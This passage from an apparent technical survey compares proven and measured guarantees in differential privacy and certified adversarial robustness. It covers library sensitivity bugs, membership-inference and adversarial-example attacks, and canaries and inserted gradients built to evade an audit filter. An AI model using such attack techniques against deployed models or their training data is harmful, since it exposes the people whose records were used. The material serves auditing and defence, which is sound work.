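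where T is the number of batches. A maximum modestly above the average size makes this term negligible. They tested the method on a dataset of about 46 million advertising records. At the same noise level, the models were about as accurate as those trained with shuffling, so developers lose little by sampling in the way the proof requires.

The other repair is to change the claim. Shuffling never makes privacy worse than leaving the data in a fixed order, so a developer can truthfully report the ε for unshuffled data. In the example with σ = 0.5, that means replacing 1.96 with 10.997. Developers who want each record to appear once per epoch can get a better figure by using random allocation, which puts each record into a randomly chosen batch, independently of the others. Modi and colleagues note that standard accounting methods now cover random allocation, and *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD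 with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) gives explicit formulas for choosing the noise. However, these results do not validate an old Poisson figure for a model trained on shuffled data.

### Finding the faulty line in a library

Many developers get their privacy code from a library. They call a function that adds noise, passing it a value and a declared sensitivity. Attacking the finished program may reveal that it leaks, but it takes many runs and does not show which call is wrong. In the February 2026 audit of 12 libraries, Cebere and colleagues used a grey-box method, meaning that they could inspect the program's intermediate values but treated the noise functions themselves as sealed boxes. The method has three steps:

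1. **Record.** Run the program on a dataset D. Save the input, settings and output of every noise function, along with the state of the random-number generator.
2. **Replay.** Run it on a neighbouring dataset D′ with the same random numbers. Each noise function returns its saved output instead of computing a new one.
3. **Compare.** The inputs to each noise function may differ between the runs, but by no more than the declared sensitivity. Everything else should be identical.

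Their demonstration program counts the records, doubles the count and adds noise. The programmer has declared a sensitivity of 1 and an ε of 1. D has three records and D′ has four, so the noise function receives 6 in the first run and 8 in the second. These inputs differ by 2, more than the declared sensitivity, so two runs are enough to expose the error. The program uses Laplace noise, for which the true ε is the true sensitivity divided by the scale of the noise. The scale is 1, so the true ε is 2, and one person's record can make a result up to 7.4 times as likely, rather than the 2.7 times allowed by the declared ε.

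The method looks for four kinds of error:

- **Private data in code that should not depend on it.** The logistic regression in Diffprivlib, IBM's library, reads the list of possible labels from the data. If only one patient has a certain diagnosis, the list shows whether that patient's record is present.
- **Wrong sensitivity.** Diffprivlib's linear regression should square whichever limit of a variable is larger in size, but it uses only the lower limit. For a variable between 0 and 10, that gives 0 instead of 100. In another library, Private-PGM, one function subtracts two error scores, each of which can shift by 2. They can shift in opposite directions, so the sensitivity is 4. The original research code had the right value, but the library's version has a lower one.
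- **Wrong amount of noise.** In the Synthcity library, the formula for the noise gives zero when one setting equals the number of columns, so the program releases exact values. A program from the company MOSTLY AI can spend its ε twice on the same column and count it once.
- **A faulty noise function.** Replaying saved outputs cannot reveal this, so the auditors run the function many times on the two recorded inputs and estimate its privacy loss from the results.

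The 13 violations differ greatly in severity. Opacus calculates its average batch size from the number of records, which is private if neighbouring datasets differ by one record, but the resulting leak matters mainly for small datasets. An error in SmartNoise SQL only makes the stated bound looser than necessary, so it doesn't put anyone's privacy at risk. The count may also be too low, because Cebere and colleagues stopped at the first error in each implementation. They found no violations in several libraries, including JAX Privacy and TensorFlow Privacy, but they tested only some datasets and code paths.

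Cebere and colleagues reported the errors privately to the maintainers and allowed 60 days for fixes, but their paper does not yet say what the maintainers changed. Someone had reported a similar problem in Opacus more than two years earlier, and it remained unfixed. They recommend that each library state which datasets it counts as neighbours. If neighbours always have the same number of records, that number can be public and the Opacus calculation is harmless. Otherwise, users should supply a public value or use some of their ε to estimate it.

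A sensitivity that is correct on paper can also be too low for the actual program, because computer arithmetic differs from exact arithmetic. This difference affects robustness certificates too. Suppose a program stores sums as whole numbers from 0 to 255 and starts again from 0 when a sum gets too large. Adding a record with the value 1 can then change the sum from 255 to 0, so the sensitivity is 255 instead of 1. Real programs use much larger ranges, but *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* (Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues, 2022) found faults of this type in essentially every differential privacy library. Some came from overflow, as in this example, and others from rounding decimals or adding them in a different order.

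In all but 3 of 20,000 runs of one experiment, Casacuberta and colleagues identified which of two neighbouring datasets a program had used. If ε had been 0.5, as claimed, an attacker could have achieved only about 62% accuracy. The researchers had to construct unusual datasets for this, so the danger is greatest for systems that let outsiders write their own queries. They gave the maintainers 30 days' notice, and all indicated they were working on the problem. One repair is to check in advance that the largest possible sum fits in the available range. Another converts decimals to whole numbers and adds the noise before converting back, which avoids rounding errors in the sum. The researchers belong to the team behind OpenDP, one of the affected libraries, and discovered the faults while writing proofs for its components.

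## Leakage far below the proven bound

Developers accept large values of ε because small ones reduce accuracy too much. In the CIFAR-10 results that Modi and colleagues cite, the best network with ε near 1 classified about 60% of test images correctly, compared with more than 99% for networks trained without privacy. Accuracy above 80% required an ε of about 8.

An ε of 8 permits nearly any attack. Suppose an attacker wrongly guesses "present" for 1% of the patients who are absent from the hospital's data. One half of the definition caps the true positive rate at 2,981 times that, or almost 3,000%, which is no limit. The other half, with the two datasets exchanged, requires the attacker to miss at least 0.033% of the patients who are present, so an attack that caught 99.96% of them would be consistent with the proof.

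Some of this weakness comes from quoting a single pair (ε, δ). *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) describes an image classifier trained for 2,000 steps. At a false positive rate of 10%, the pair alone would allow a true positive rate of 99.95%, but the full trade-off curve allows only 61%. That curve is almost exactly the one for two bell curves about 1.56 standard deviations apart, so an attacker with a false positive rate of 1% could catch at most about 22% of the members. Accounting programs already calculate the whole curve, and Gomez and colleagues recommend reporting μ, the distance between the bell curves. This also makes models easier to compare, because an algorithm with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

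A limit of 22% is still far from reassuring, and developers who deploy such models are betting that the true leakage is smaller.

### Five defences without proofs

A developer who thinks the proof is worth little might choose a training method that has no proof but seems to resist attacks. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) retested five such methods on CIFAR-10 and found that earlier tests had understated the leakage about tenfold.

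One cause was averaging leakage over all records. Aerni and colleagues imagine a program that publishes whether one named person is in the data and reveals nothing about anyone else. With enough other people in the test, its average leakage looks negligible. A milder version of this problem occurs with real data. Using 20,000 networks trained without any defence, they calculated how often an attack detected each CIFAR-10 image at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detection rate averaged over all images, the usual measure, was 4%, but the rate for the most exposed image was 99.9%. They therefore tested each defence on 500 canaries that imitate the most exposed records, and included each canary in the training data of half of 64 models.

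The earlier attacks were also poorly matched to the defences. A defence called HAMP scrambles the confidence scores that most membership attacks use, and a standard attack detected only 2.1% of members. Aerni and colleagues instead shifted and flipped each picture in 18 ways and recorded only whether the model gave the expected label, which nearly tripled the detection rate.

Another defence, SELENA, trains several "teacher" networks on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final network on each image using only the outputs of teachers that were not trained on that image. SELENA comes with a correct proof that the teachers' outputs reveal nothing about an image if the final network uses their outputs for that image alone, but in practice it uses their outputs for every image. If a picture of a dog is mislabelled "truck" and a nearly identical picture is also in the data, a teacher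 trained on the first picture will label the second one a truck, and the final network will learn the mistake from that output. The attack detected 13.8% of isolated mislabelled pictures and 52.7% of those with a duplicate that might also be in the training data.

Aerni and colleagues then ran the same kind of test on two versions of DP-SGD, both with so little noise that the privacy guarantee was meaningless. The first version reached 88% accuracy with ε above 3,000, and the second reached 91% with ε above 100 million. The least leaky of the five unproved defences was slightly less accurate than the first version and leaked ten times as much. The unproved defences that were about as accurate as the second version all leaked at least 5.5 times as much.

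These results come from one dataset. Two of the defences reached 92–93% accuracy, but DP-SGD no longer gave reasonable protection when the researchers pushed it to about 92%. They knew of no attack that exploits how DP-SGD works using only the final model, so they used the standard attack. A better one might reduce DP-SGD's advantage.

### How training can protect more than its proof shows

Clipping and noise act on every record, while ε describes the worst record the definition allows. In a simplified run, every record enters every batch, training takes 100 steps, and σ = 1. The proof must cover a record whose gradient has the full length C at every step. Such a record shifts the attacker's measurement by one standard deviation per step. Combined over 100 steps, the "present" and "absent" curves are √100 = 10 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an ε of about 92 at δ = 0.00001.

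If a patient's gradients are a tenth as long as C, clipping leaves them unchanged. The noise stays the same, so the curves are only one standard deviation apart. Even an attacker who watches every step can detect this patient in at most 9% of runs at a false positive rate of 1%. An attacker who sees only the final model will generally do worse. The hospital cannot promise every patient the 9% limit, because gradient length depends on the record, and an unusual record may produce longer gradients.

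Leakage also depends on what the attacker knows. In *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* (2024), Lowy, Li and colleagues replaced the attacker who knows every record but one with an attacker who has a list of candidates, a random half of which forms the dataset. For the hospital, this attacker would know the names and details of 20,000 people and that 10,000 of them are in the data.

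Lowy and colleagues studied the exponential mechanism, a program that chooses an option at random but favours those that fit the data best. For some populations, a program with ε = 7.5 against the all-knowing attacker had an equivalent ε of only 0.1 against the attacker with the list. That limits the attacker with the list to 52.5% correct guesses, while the limit for the all-knowing attacker is more than 99.9%. The benefit was largest when the records resembled one another and shrank when some of them stood out. The calculation depends on the population and on what the attacker doesn't know, so a hospital that relied on it would have to justify its assumptions about both. It also applies to simpler programs than a neural network trained with DP-SGD.

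### Making the measured ε a target

In August 2026, Modi and colleagues proposed that developers try to lower the ε that audits measure as well as the ε they can prove. Their method adds a filter to DP-SGD that scores each record during training, for example by the size of the largest entry in the record's gradient. After each pass through the data, the filter permanently drops the highest-scoring records in each class. Dropping five images per class each time removes 10% of CIFAR-10's training set over 100 passes.

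The proven bound stays the same even though the filter removes records according to their contents. Each score depends only on the record and on the current model, which the noise already protects. Suppose the hospital's patients have scores of 9, 7, 5 and 3, and the filter drops the top two, leaving 5 and 3. If another patient joins with a score of 8, the filter drops 9 and 8, leaving 7, 5 and 3. The two remaining datasets still differ in one record, as the proof requires. A filter that compared each patient with the average of the whole dataset would not have this property, because one new patient could change everyone's score.

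Modi and colleagues audited the final models with several kinds of planted image, at a claimed ε of 10:

| Dataset | Canary | Measured ε without the filter | Measured ε with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Mislabelled image | 0.47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Image altered to fool the model | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | Image along the direction of least variation | 2.93 | 0 |
| MNIST | Mislabelled image | 2.45 | 0.69 |
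| MNIST | Image altered to fool the model | 3.03 | 0 |
| MNIST | Image along the direction of least variation | 3.46 | 0 |

Test accuracy fell by about one percentage point or less in these experiments, but on a dataset of shopping records it fell from 87.7% to 83.1% at the same claimed ε.

The audits chose thresholds and calculated bounds on the same data, and they relied on the bell-curve assumption. Both shortcuts usually raise the estimates, so they don't make the filter look more effective than it is. An MNIST audit with 1,000 models used stricter methods, choosing the threshold on separate data and calculating exact confidence limits. Its lower bound was 0.89 without the filter and zero with it. In many of the smaller audits, strict methods gave zero both with and without the filter, so those results can't be used to compare the two.

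The audit results may be near zero because the filter really reduces what an attacker can learn, in which case the proven ε of 10 is much too pessimistic for these models. Or the filter may remove exactly the kind of record that auditors plant, so the audits miss leakage that is still there. Modi and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

They tried to distinguish between the two interpretations by building a canary to evade the filter. A program altered a mislabelled picture 50 times, simulating training after each change, to make it fit its wrong label and keep its score below the cut-off. The filter removed the original picture after about 6 passes on average and the altered ones after 13 to 17. None lasted for all 100 passes. The alterations also made the picture harder to detect in an unfiltered model, where the lower bound fell from 2.45 to 1.96. With the filter, the bound was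 0.65 for the original picture and zero for the altered one. The search did not find a canary that was ordinary enough to stay in the data but conspicuous enough to leave a trace.

Attackers who could insert gradients directly did much better. In one test, Modi and colleagues inserted 500 gradients with scores just below the cut-off, and the filter made no difference to the leakage. In another, they inserted 500 gradients in one direction and 600 slightly smaller ones in the opposite direction, so that the two groups cancelled out. The filter removed the larger gradients, so nothing cancelled the smaller ones, and the measured ε rose from 4.43 to 27.26. These figures describe the detection of hundreds of records at once, so they do not contradict a limit of 10 for one record, but they show that the filter can increase leakage. The attacker had to know the filter's settings, and the researchers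 could not get the same effect with planted inputs because they could not control the size of the gradients throughout training.

The favourable reading is therefore reasonable when the attacker can plant a single odd record and later sees only the finished model. A dropped record stops influencing training, which protects its owner but also means the model learns less from unusual people. In an experiment with coloured digits, the filter removed every member of a minority that made up 0.5% of each class. When the minority made up 25%, the filter removed 3–4% of it, compared with about 1% of the majority.

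If a developer adjusts a filter until the available audits measure an ε of zero, those audits no longer provide an independent check. Audits designed afterwards are more informative. Modi and colleagues expect designers and auditors to compete in this way, and they say their measure is not a formal guarantee against all attacks.

### Whose data VaultGemma protects

Google's VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, has a much stronger guarantee than these image classifiers. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). They formed batches by Poisson sampling with a maximum size, which avoided the mismatch between shuffled data and a proof that assumes Poisson sampling.

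This bound rules out a lot of leakage. Suppose a random ten-digit account number appears in only one training sequence. A model not trained on that sequence would produce the number on a given attempt with a probability of one in ten billion. Training on the sequence can raise that probability to at most e² times as much plus δ, or about 8.5 in ten billion.

The test results agree with the proof. Sinha and colleagues took about a million samples of the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and compared its continuation with the next 50. They found no copies, even when they counted continuations that differed by up to 10%. The earlier Gemma models, which were trained without differential privacy, all reproduced some of their training data in such tests.

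A test that finds no memorisation in a million samples can still miss rare cases. If the samples were representative, then with 95% confidence, fewer than about three in a million sequences were memorised. The training data contain 13 trillion tokens, or nearly 13 billion sequences, so up to about 38,000 sequences could be memorised without the test finding any.

Measured leakage also depends on the choice of test. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) studied Pythia-6.9B, a model trained without differential privacy. In membership tests on models of this family, repeated sampling added no significant information beyond what a simple classifier could infer from the text alone. For each of 500 training documents, Maricato then gave the model the text just before an email address or telephone number and sampled 32 continuations. For 83 documents, the model produced the exact address or number, but did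 not produce it after unrelated text. A search for copied passages of 50 tokens could miss leaks this short.

Private training made VaultGemma less capable. Its benchmark scores are similar to those of GPT-2, a model from 2019. It answered 11% of the questions on one trivia test, compared with 40% for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, also found that it stated more falsehoods than the ordinary Gemma models.

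The guarantee is also limited because it protects each sequence as a separate record, even when two sequences are identical. Sinha and colleagues sampled some sources more heavily than others, so a document could appear in the training data up to seven times, although documents from most sources appeared fewer than three times. Assessing what the model reveals about a document's contents therefore requires considering all its copies together.

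Group privacy extends the guarantee from one copy to several. Removing one copy can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e², apart from δ, and each further removal can change it by e² again. For seven copies the factor is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, so the document's ε is 14. The allowance δ also grows, from 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ to about 0.00002, because each further removal multiplies the allowances from earlier ones. If the account number appears in seven sequences, the limit on the probability that the model produces it rises from 8.5 in ten billion to about 1.4 in ten thousand.

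Length weakens the guarantee just as repetition does. A medical file of 10,000 tokens fills about ten sequences, so a single copy has an ε of about 20. A short document can also be split across two sequences, because the software packs texts together to fill each one. A person mentioned on 100 web pages would have an ε of at least 200, which is no guarantee. To guarantee ε = 2 for each person, Google would have to identify all the text about that person and limit its combined influence, which is hard with data from the open web.

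These larger figures are upper bounds, and the true leakage from seven copies may be far below them. Ramesh and colleagues varied how often facts appeared in the data and found that a model trained with differential privacy learns a fact only after it recurs several times. With stricter values of ε, the models failed to learn facts even when they appeared much more often. But a model needs some repetition to learn public facts, and training treats private facts that are repeated as often in the same way.

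### When a better attack arrives

A stronger attack can sharply raise measured leakage without any change to the model. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski fine-tuned GPT-2 on encyclopedia articles without differential privacy. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, their new attack detected 14.0% of the training texts, compared with 1.8% for the best earlier attack.

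Earlier attacks mostly combined the model's predictions for every token in a text. Ilić and colleagues got better results by using only the tokens that the fine-tuned model predicted wrongly. Training changes little for tokens the model already predicts well, but where the prediction is wrong, it raises the probability of the right token, often without making it the top choice. The attack compares these probabilities with those of the original model and divides the total increase by the total decrease. A high ratio suggests that the text was in the training data. The attack needs one pass through each model and no training, so it also takes less compute than the method it beat.

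Ilić and colleagues found much less leakage from models fine-tuned with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. For GPT-2 on news articles, detection at a 1% false positive rate fell from 82.6% to 1.5%, but for the larger Llama-2 model it was still 17.6%. LoRA has no privacy proof, so the low figure for GPT-2 reflects only current attacks. A later one could overturn it, as this one overturned the 1.8%.

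A proof limits such surprises only if its ε is small enough. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, ε = 2 caps the detection rate of any attack on a single sequence at about 0.74%, while ε = 8 caps it at 99.97%.

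## The gap between certified and attacked accuracy

Image classification also has a gap between proofs and attacks, which researchers measure by counting pictures. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures for which someone has proved that the network's label stays correct under every permitted change. Attacked accuracy is the share that the network still labels correctly after the strongest attack tried.

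### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, to make a model get it wrong. An altered photograph of a dog may look the same to a person, but the network labels it a truck. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) show an ordinary network whose lead for the right label on a CIFAR-10 picture vanishes at a distance of about 0.07. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the picture's colour values, which run from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 of these values, so an attacker can cover that distance by changing each one by about a third of a step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

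The perturbation region is the set of altered images that a proof or test covers. In one common benchmark, the attacker can change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. Other work instead limits the total distance between the original and altered images.

Attackers usually use the network's gradients to search the region. In projected gradient descent, the attacker shifts each colour value in the direction that increases the network's error, moves any value that has left the region back to its edge, and repeats. The standard test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. If all four fail on a picture the network labels correctly, the picture counts towards attacked accuracy.

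### Carrying intervals through a network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a way to certify a picture by replacing each number in the network's calculation with a range. Suppose a tiny network receives two pixels with brightness x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4. It has two neurons and a score:

*h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), score = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5.*

A positive score means "dog". Here h₁ is 0.9 and h₂ is 0.1, so the score is 0.3.

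If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.05, then x₁ lies between 0.45 and 0.55, and x₂ between 0.35 and 0.45. Then h₁ is between 0.8 and 1.0, and h₂ is between 0 and 0.2. The score cannot fall below 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, which proves that the label stays "dog".

If the attacker can change each pixel by 0.1, h₁ can be as low as 0.7 and h₂ as high as 0.3. The lower limit on the score is then −0.1, so the method fails to certify the picture. Yet no attack can succeed, because the true minimum score is 0.1. The first neuron reaches 0.7 only when x₁ is 0.4, and the second reaches 0.3 only when x₁ is 0.6. The method computes each neuron's interval separately, so its lower limit combines two values that no single picture can produce.

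An exact method can recover the proof by splitting the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the score equals 2x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.1. If x₁ is smaller, h₂ is zero and the score is at least 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.2. Both cases are safe. There are two cases because the intervals left one neuron's state uncertain. With 50 such neurons there could be more than a quadrillion, although good solvers rule out many of them together. Exact verification of ordinary networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

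### Certifying a majority vote

Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, runs the network on many noisy copies of the picture, and takes the most common label. Moving the original picture slightly changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so a label with a large lead keeps it. If the network gives a noisy copy the leading label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, no change within distance R can alter the result of the vote, where

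*R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).*

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives 2.33 for 0.99 and −2.33 for 0.01. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

Nobody knows p_A exactly, so this certificate is statistical. The tester estimates p_A from a sample of noisy copies and uses a lower confidence limit. At 99.9% confidence, each certificate has up to a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, so a test of 10,000 pictures could produce about ten false certificates.

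The sample size also limits the certified radius. Even if every noisy copy gets the same label, with σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, 1,000 copies certify a radius of at most 1.23, 100,000 copies 1.91, and a million copies 2.17. These limits halve at σ = 0.25, so 100,000 copies cannot certify a radius of 1. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that on CIFAR-10, plain smoothing with σ = 0.25 certified 26.1% of pictures at radius 0.75 and none at radius 1. Raising σ to 0.5 extended the certificates to radius 1.5, but the share of unattacked pictures labelled correctly fell from 75.3% to 65.2%.

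### Which figure limits which

If a picture's certificate is valid, every attack within the certified region fails. Every certified picture therefore survives the attack test, so certified accuracy cannot exceed attacked accuracy. The network's true accuracy against the best possible attacker lies between the two. Pictures in the gap are undecided, since nobody has found an adversarial example for them or proved that none exists.

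This ordering holds only if both figures are for the same model and the same region. A smoothing certificate covers the vote, so an attack on the underlying network does not test it. The regions can also differ. Dhar and colleagues compare certificates that limit total distance with attacks that limit each colour value. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 moves it a distance of 1.74, far outside a certified radius of 0.25. But that radius also covers changing a single value by 0.25, which is more than the 8/255 limit allows. Neither region contains the other, so certified accuracy could be higher than attacked accuracy without contradiction. When the model and region do match, a higher certified figure means that some certificate is false, perhaps because of rounding in computer arithmetic.

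Loose bounds widen the gap, as in the two-neuron example, and in deep networks the looseness accumulates from layer to layer. Limited solver time widens it further. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) first ran AutoAttack on each correctly labelled picture. If the attack failed, they tried IBP, then two tighter approximations, and finally an exact search, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. Any picture still undecided at the limit counted as uncertified.

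Giving a verifier more time does not always help much. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, cut the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds to 100. Verifying the networks from one training method then took 208 hours instead of 1,311, and the best available trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy did not change. However, they had trained these networks to be easy to verify, which matters more than the time limit.

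Adversarial training fits a network to the adversarial examples that an attack finds, so it reduces a lower bound on the worst error in the region of allowed perturbations. Certified training instead reduces an upper bound, usually the one from interval bound propagation (IBP). This favours weights that keep the intervals narrow, which leaves the network less freedom to fit the images.

Networks trained by different methods can rank differently on attacked and certified accuracy. At the smaller limit of 2/255, Melis and colleagues compared their method, AD-CERT, with CC-DIST, a method from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). The CC-DIST network had higher attacked accuracy, 69.97% against 68.38%, but lower certified accuracy, 59.80% against 65.20%. The comparison used settings chosen for AD-CERT, and CC-DIST's published certified accuracy is 64.60%,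 so the real difference in certified accuracy is probably smaller than 5.4 points.

### A robust teacher and a certified student

AD-CERT, published in June 2026, tries to combine the two kinds of training. Melis and colleagues first trained a "teacher" network on adversarial examples. They then trained a "student" with the same seven-layer architecture to reduce

*(1 − α) · (mismatch with the teacher) + α · (error bound from IBP).*

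The mismatch is the difference between the student's output on an attacked picture and the teacher's output on the clean one, so the student learns to treat the attacked picture as the teacher treats the clean one. The number α controls the balance and was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

The teacher classified 73.55% of clean pictures correctly and 41.99% under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten test pictures within 1,000 seconds each. The student classified only 53.69% of clean pictures correctly and 36.69% under attack, and 35.84% were certified.

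Melis and colleagues put the teacher's certified accuracy at about zero. Ten pictures are weak evidence for that, since a network with a certified accuracy of 25% would have none of ten pictures certified about once in 18 tries. Their other teachers make the conclusion more convincing. On handwritten digits with a small perturbation limit, the teacher kept 98.97% accuracy under attack, so nearly all of the first ten digits were probably safe, yet the verifier certified none of them. A full test of the CIFAR-10 teacher would take 49 days on one machine, at 1,000 seconds for each of the 4,199 pictures that survived the attack.

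The student's certified accuracy varied little across three training runs, averaging 35.78% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. The reported figures may still be slightly high, because Melis and colleagues chose this teacher after comparing students on the same test images.

The teacher gets 1,986 more of the 10,000 clean pictures right than the student does. It also does better against every attack in the test, with 4,199 correct pictures to the student's 3,669. However, a better attack could lower the teacher's figure to any number, while the student's cannot fall below 3,584 as long as the verifier is sound and the attacker stays within 8/255. The teacher would drop below that floor if a new attack broke another 616 pictures, about one in seven of those that survived. Nobody knows whether such an attack exists. A developer choosing between the two networks has to decide whether the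 student's guarantee is worth many more mistakes on clean pictures, which depends on how often attackers appear and how much harm they can do.

### The best figures on the benchmark

The best attacked accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is much higher than either network's. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The top network was 75.28% accurate under attack and 93.6% accurate on clean images. It combines a very large convolutional network, WideResNet-94-16, with MeanSparse, a method that filters out small variations inside a trained network.

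The network had already reached about 74% without MeanSparse. According to Brau and colleagues, its training used 300 million images generated by a diffusion model, compared with the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 itself. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the version without MeanSparse as first on the leaderboard. AutoAttack was not designed around MeanSparse, so an adaptive attack might reduce the 75.28%.

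The highest certified figure comes from SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz network, which means that none of its output scores can change by more than the largest change in any colour value. If no colour value changes by more than 8/255, the winning score can fall by at most 8/255 and a rival can rise by at most 8/255, so a lead of more than 16/255 proves that the label won't change. Checking this takes a single run of the network. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) reported 40.39% certified accuracy without extra data, and *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) raised it to 41.78% with generated images.

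| Network | Architecture | Extra training data | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated images | 93.6% | 75.28% | Not reported |
| AD-CERT teacher | Seven-layer convolutional | None | 73.55% | 41.99% | 0 of 10 pictures |
| AD-CERT student | Seven-layer convolutional | None | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
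| SortNet | 1-Lipschitz | None | 54.84% | Not reported | 40.39% |
| SortNet | 1-Lipschitz | Generated images | About 55% | Not reported | 41.78% |

The two records are 33.5 points apart, but they belong to different networks, so they are not lower and upper bounds on the robustness of either one. In the AD-CERT results, the student's certified and attacked accuracy differ by only 0.85 points, so loose proofs explain very little of the gap. The student's attacked accuracy is 5.3 points below the teacher's, which is roughly the accuracy lost by making the network certifiable. The teacher is in turn 33.3 points below the MeanSparse network, which is far larger and learned from far more data. At this scale, certified networks lag mainly because they have gained much less from size and data.

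Certified training methods have also improved slowly. Kaulen and colleagues found that IBP-based methods have stalled at a perturbation size of 8/255, where the original method is still competitive with its successors when properly tuned. Some reported progress is illusory because researchers commonly tune their methods on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, every set of trade-offs got worse.

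### Why frontier models have no such certificates

The largest networks with useful certificates are image classifiers. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained 1-Lipschitz networks with one and two billion parameters on ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 kinds of object. The larger architecture reached 41.2% certified accuracy at a distance of 36/255, with 57.0% clean accuracy. A second version reached 22.4% certified accuracy at a distance of 1. The best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison gets 91% right. The smaller distance is also tiny. Spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 colour values in a typical picture, it changes each value by less than a tenth of a step on the 0–255 scale.

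Hu and colleagues had to avoid attention, the operation that lets transformers, including nearly all large language models, relate parts of their input. Attention multiplies parts of the input together, so the effect of a small change depends on the size of the numbers involved. The same is true of squaring a number. Adding 0.1 to 1 raises its square by 0.21, but adding 0.1 to 100 raises its square by about 20. No single constant limits the effect for every input. Researchers have built modified forms of attention that have such a limit, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks.

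IBP's bounds loosen with depth, and the number of cases in exact search can double with each uncertain neuron. Smoothing works with any architecture, but every certificate needs many runs of the model. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) applied it to existing models with 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 picture and 10,000 of each ImageNet picture. For a model that takes one second per answer, 100,000 runs would take about 28 hours. Some classifiers also need many calculations for each noisy copy, and the one in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) required between 100 million and a billion network evaluations per picture.

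Language adds a difficulty that faster computers would not remove. Brau and colleagues describe certificates for text classifiers that cover a certain number of edits to the input. A certificate for a few edits could be valid and still provide little assurance against attacks on a chatbot, because an attacker can rewrite the entire message and the harm lies in the content of a long answer, not in a changed label.

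In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) propose certifying a small classifier on top of a large pretrained model that converts each picture into a list of numbers. They assume that the lists for each class form an approximately bell-shaped cloud, and they prove that certified accuracy declines gradually as the real data depart from this shape. They argue that some such assumption is necessary because certifying robustness is inherently hard for arbitrary data. Their method also needs a limit on how much the large model magnifies small changes to a picture. A developer using it would have to check both assumptions on the deployed system.

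## Adversarial examples that certificates miss

Researchers have found adversarial examples inside certified regions, because computers round numbers but most proofs assume exact arithmetic. They have also found harmful changes outside these regions, where a true certificate can still mislead people who rely on it.

### Rounding errors inside the region

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, a format with a fixed number of significant digits. The 64-bit version can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, about nine quadrillion, but only every second one just above that. Take the sum

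*2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³.*

In double-precision arithmetic, a computer that evaluates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gets 0, because it cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it to 2⁵³. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 1, the right answer.

Certificates depend on long sums of this kind. The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and picks one of two labels according to whether the total is positive. Its exact certified radius is the distance from the input x to the boundary between the labels:

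*R = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖,*

where w is the list of weights and ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the computer rounds R up, the certified region extends slightly past the boundary, and inputs in that sliver get the other label.

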